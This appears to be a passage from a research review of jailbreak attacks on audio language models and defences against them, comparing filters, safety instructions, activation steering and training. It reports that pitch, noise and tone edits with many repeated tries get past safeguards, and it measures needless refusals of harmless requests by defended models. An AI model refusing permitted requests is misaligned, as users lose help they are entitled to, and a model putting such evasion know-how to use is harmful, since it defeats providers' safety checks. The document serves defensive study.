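A system that refuses everything scores 50%, as does one that answers everything. On the paired requests, Qwen2-Audio scored 70.2% without an instruction, 69.8% with AdaShield and 63.2% with FigStep. The instructions made it refuse more often but did not make it better at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones. The score weights both kinds of error equally, but a service might reasonably accept several needless refusals to prevent one dangerous answer.

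### Filtering answers during longer searches

A filter on the model's answer never receives the edited sound. Peng and colleagues tested two such filters, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, along with three typed safety instructions. The average attack success rates for their twelve models, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Unedited speech | Any of 18 edits | Any of up to 600 versions |
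|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 54.2 | 88.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 0.4 | 37.8 | 72.9 |
| Azure on answers | 12.6 | 42.0 | 81.8 |
| JailbreakBench instruction | 11.9 | 40.8 | 82.5 |
| FigStep instruction | 9.2 | 30.4 | 80.2 |
| AdaShield instruction | 9.4 | 30.2 | 60.2 |

The table corrects the paper's column headings, which seem to be out of order. Under the printed headings, Llama Guard would have cut the rate for 18 edits from 45.4% to 11.2%, and AdaShield would have cut it to 28.4%. For up to 600 versions, Llama Guard would have cut the rate from 54.2% to 37.8%, and AdaShield to 30.2%.

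Even with this correction, Llama Guard's result for the 18 edits is puzzling. On unedited speech, it missed only about one in 50 harmful answers. If it missed answers to edited speech equally often and independently, a request that drew harmful answers to all 18 versions would have about a 29% chance of getting at least one past the filter. In the table, about 70% of the requests that succeeded without the filter still succeeded with it. Either Llama Guard missed far more answers to edited speech, or some of the paper's defended results are also mixed up. If they are mixed up, the rate for 18 edits could be the printed 11.2%.

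The 72.9% figure more clearly belongs to the test with up to 600 versions. A filter that only blocks answers can't raise the success rate, so the figure can't come from either of the tests with undefended rates of 45.4% and 54.2%. No defence in the table worked well in the longer search. Even with AdaShield, the most effective, three in five requests still succeeded.

The defences did slow successful attacks, raising the average number of tries in the longer search from 57.7 without a defence to 105.5 with AdaShield and 118.1 with Azure. However, someone running an open model can remove the instruction or filter.

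To measure how the defences affect ordinary users, Peng and colleagues asked the models 455 spoken multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. AdaShield lowered accuracy by up to 6.3%, while the answer filters had little effect. These questions are unlikely to resemble harmful requests, so they probably reveal little about needless refusals. If Llama Guard both filtered and judged the answers, it would tend to score well, since it would already have blocked the answers it classifies as harmful. Peng and colleagues avoided this by using GPT-4o as the judge.

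### Changing activations and weights

*SPIRIT* tries to undo the effect of a perturbation inside the model. Djanibekov and colleagues compare the activations for a clean recording with those for an attacked version and rank the neurons by how much they change. They then replace the activations of the most sensitive neurons with their clean values. Since a deployed model has no clean copy of the user's recording, a denoising program can approximate one. The researchers also try setting the activations to zero or adding a constant to them.

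Djanibekov and colleagues report robustness of up to 99%, with little loss of performance and no retraining, but this result is for optimised perturbations. Their attacker had full access to the model and computed a small sound that made a chosen affirmative reply more likely. Without a defence, this attack worked on 79.5% of requests to Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% of those to LLaMA-Omni. Random noise of limited size never worked on either model.

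Finding zero successes does not show that ordinary noise is harmless. Djanibekov and colleagues counted a success when the model gave the target reply, so other harmful answers may not have counted. They also found no successes with clean speech, whereas LLaMA-Omni often gave harmful answers to clean speech in *JALMBench*, which used different requests and a different judge. The defence might help against added noise, because a denoiser can remove some of it. It seems less suited to tone edits, since a denoiser would not normally restore a voice's original pitch.

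*SARSteer* adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it writes each token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v points towards refusal and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers compute v from written refusals. They then remove from v the main directions in which the activations for harmless requests vary, so that the change affects harmless requests less.

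Further training can change the model's weights instead. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) train audio models to refuse harmful questions without refusing many more harmless ones. Their method targets plainly spoken questions, and they acknowledge that jailbreaks and adversarial attacks on the audio may still be a risk.

Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine a detector inside the model with trained corrections. They found that a simple classifier could often tell harmful from harmless requests using activations from the middle layers, even when the model went on to give a harmful answer. Their detector reads one of these layers and gives a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, small trained components change the activations in later layers:

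h ← h + α × g × B(A(h))

A compresses the activation vector into fewer numbers, and B turns these into a correction with as many numbers as the original vector. The system increases α until the output meets a preset criterion for refusal. The corrections raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmless requests by 5.3 points with the detector and by 21.9 points without it, when they applied to every request.

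Across six models and three groups of jailbreaks, *AEGIS* lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left the tested group of jailbreaks out of training, the rate was 2.6%. In the main test, refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points from an average of about 17%. That is over a third more refusals, though Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal.

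They also retested other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The table gives the rates of harmful answers in per cent, and the last column gives the change in refusals of harmless requests in percentage points. Without a defence, the model refused 36.8% of those requests.

| Defence | Spoken text jailbreaks | Voice variations and a speech-specific jailbreak | Multi-speaker dialogues | Change in harmless refusals |
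|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Transcription | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Safety instruction | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| *SARSteer* | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | +11.3 |
| *AEGIS*, tested group left out of training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

None of the columns isolates tone, emphasis or noise. The column with voice variations comes closest to edited audio, but it combines accents, voices and languages with a separate jailbreak. Four of the six defences, including the safety instruction, raised the rate in that column. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found a large reduction with their instruction, so an instruction that works against one set of recordings may not work against another.

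Liao and colleagues were comparing their own method with its competitors, so they had an interest in the outcome. They retrained the competing methods on their own data, and other settings might have given them better results. This matters most for *SARSteer*, which is designed to limit needless refusals. In this test, it led Qwen2-Audio to refuse 78.4% of the harmless requests. They also did not test attackers who adapt to *AEGIS*, and the six models did not include SALMONN, which had reacted most strongly to single edits.

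### Training on edited recordings

The most direct remedy would be to train a model on the edits it should withstand. Developers would take harmful and harmless requests, vary their pitch, loudness and background noise, and train the model to refuse every version of the harmful ones and answer every version of the harmless ones. Developers of speech recognisers have long used similar methods to help their systems handle noisy or fast speech.

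This may well help, because safety training on clean synthetic speech did not fully protect Phi-4-Multimodal against the signal edits that Feng and colleagues tried.

The results for *AEGIS* provide a partial test with varied voices. For the group of recordings that combined voice variations with another jailbreak, Liao and colleagues trained one version of the defence with examples from that group and one without. The rates of harmful answers, in per cent, were:

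| Model | No defence | Group left out of training | Group included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Voxtral-Small | 22.8 | 13.2 | 0.6 |

Including these recordings in training greatly improved results for Gemma and Voxtral-Small. Part of the improvement may have come from examples of the other jailbreak, and the training changed only the detector and the added components. Still, the results suggest that training on particular variations works better than relying on protection to carry over from other jailbreaks.

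Adversarial training computes new perturbations against the model during training and teaches it to respond safely to them. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) used this method on a speech model with synthesised harmful requests. According to Feng and colleagues, it made the model safer than standard safety training did. The method was tested on optimised perturbations, which usually change a recording only slightly. A pitch shift of eight semitones changes it far more, so protection against these perturbations may not extend to pitch shifts.

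Training on edited audio also needs edited harmless requests. If only the harmful recordings contained crowd noise, a model could learn to refuse anything said over a crowd, including someone asking for directions on a busy street. If only harmful requests had a raised pitch, the model might needlessly refuse more requests from people with naturally high voices. Adding harmless recordings without examples of refusals could instead make the model refuse too little, since Roh and colleagues found that further training on harmless audio could greatly weaken refusals.

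Even successful training might not stop an attacker who tries many edits. If training cut the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 0.2% per independent try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 tries would fall from 33% to 4%, but in 600 tries it would still be 70%. A provider would therefore also need to limit or detect repeated attempts.

Researchers could test the method by training SALMONN-13B on tone and emphasis edits and then measuring its responses to noise, which its safety training had not included. Repeating this with each kind of edit left out in turn would show whether the model had learned to ignore changes in sound generally or only the ones it was trained on. Researchers could also play it harmless requests with the same edits and measure how many more of them it refused.
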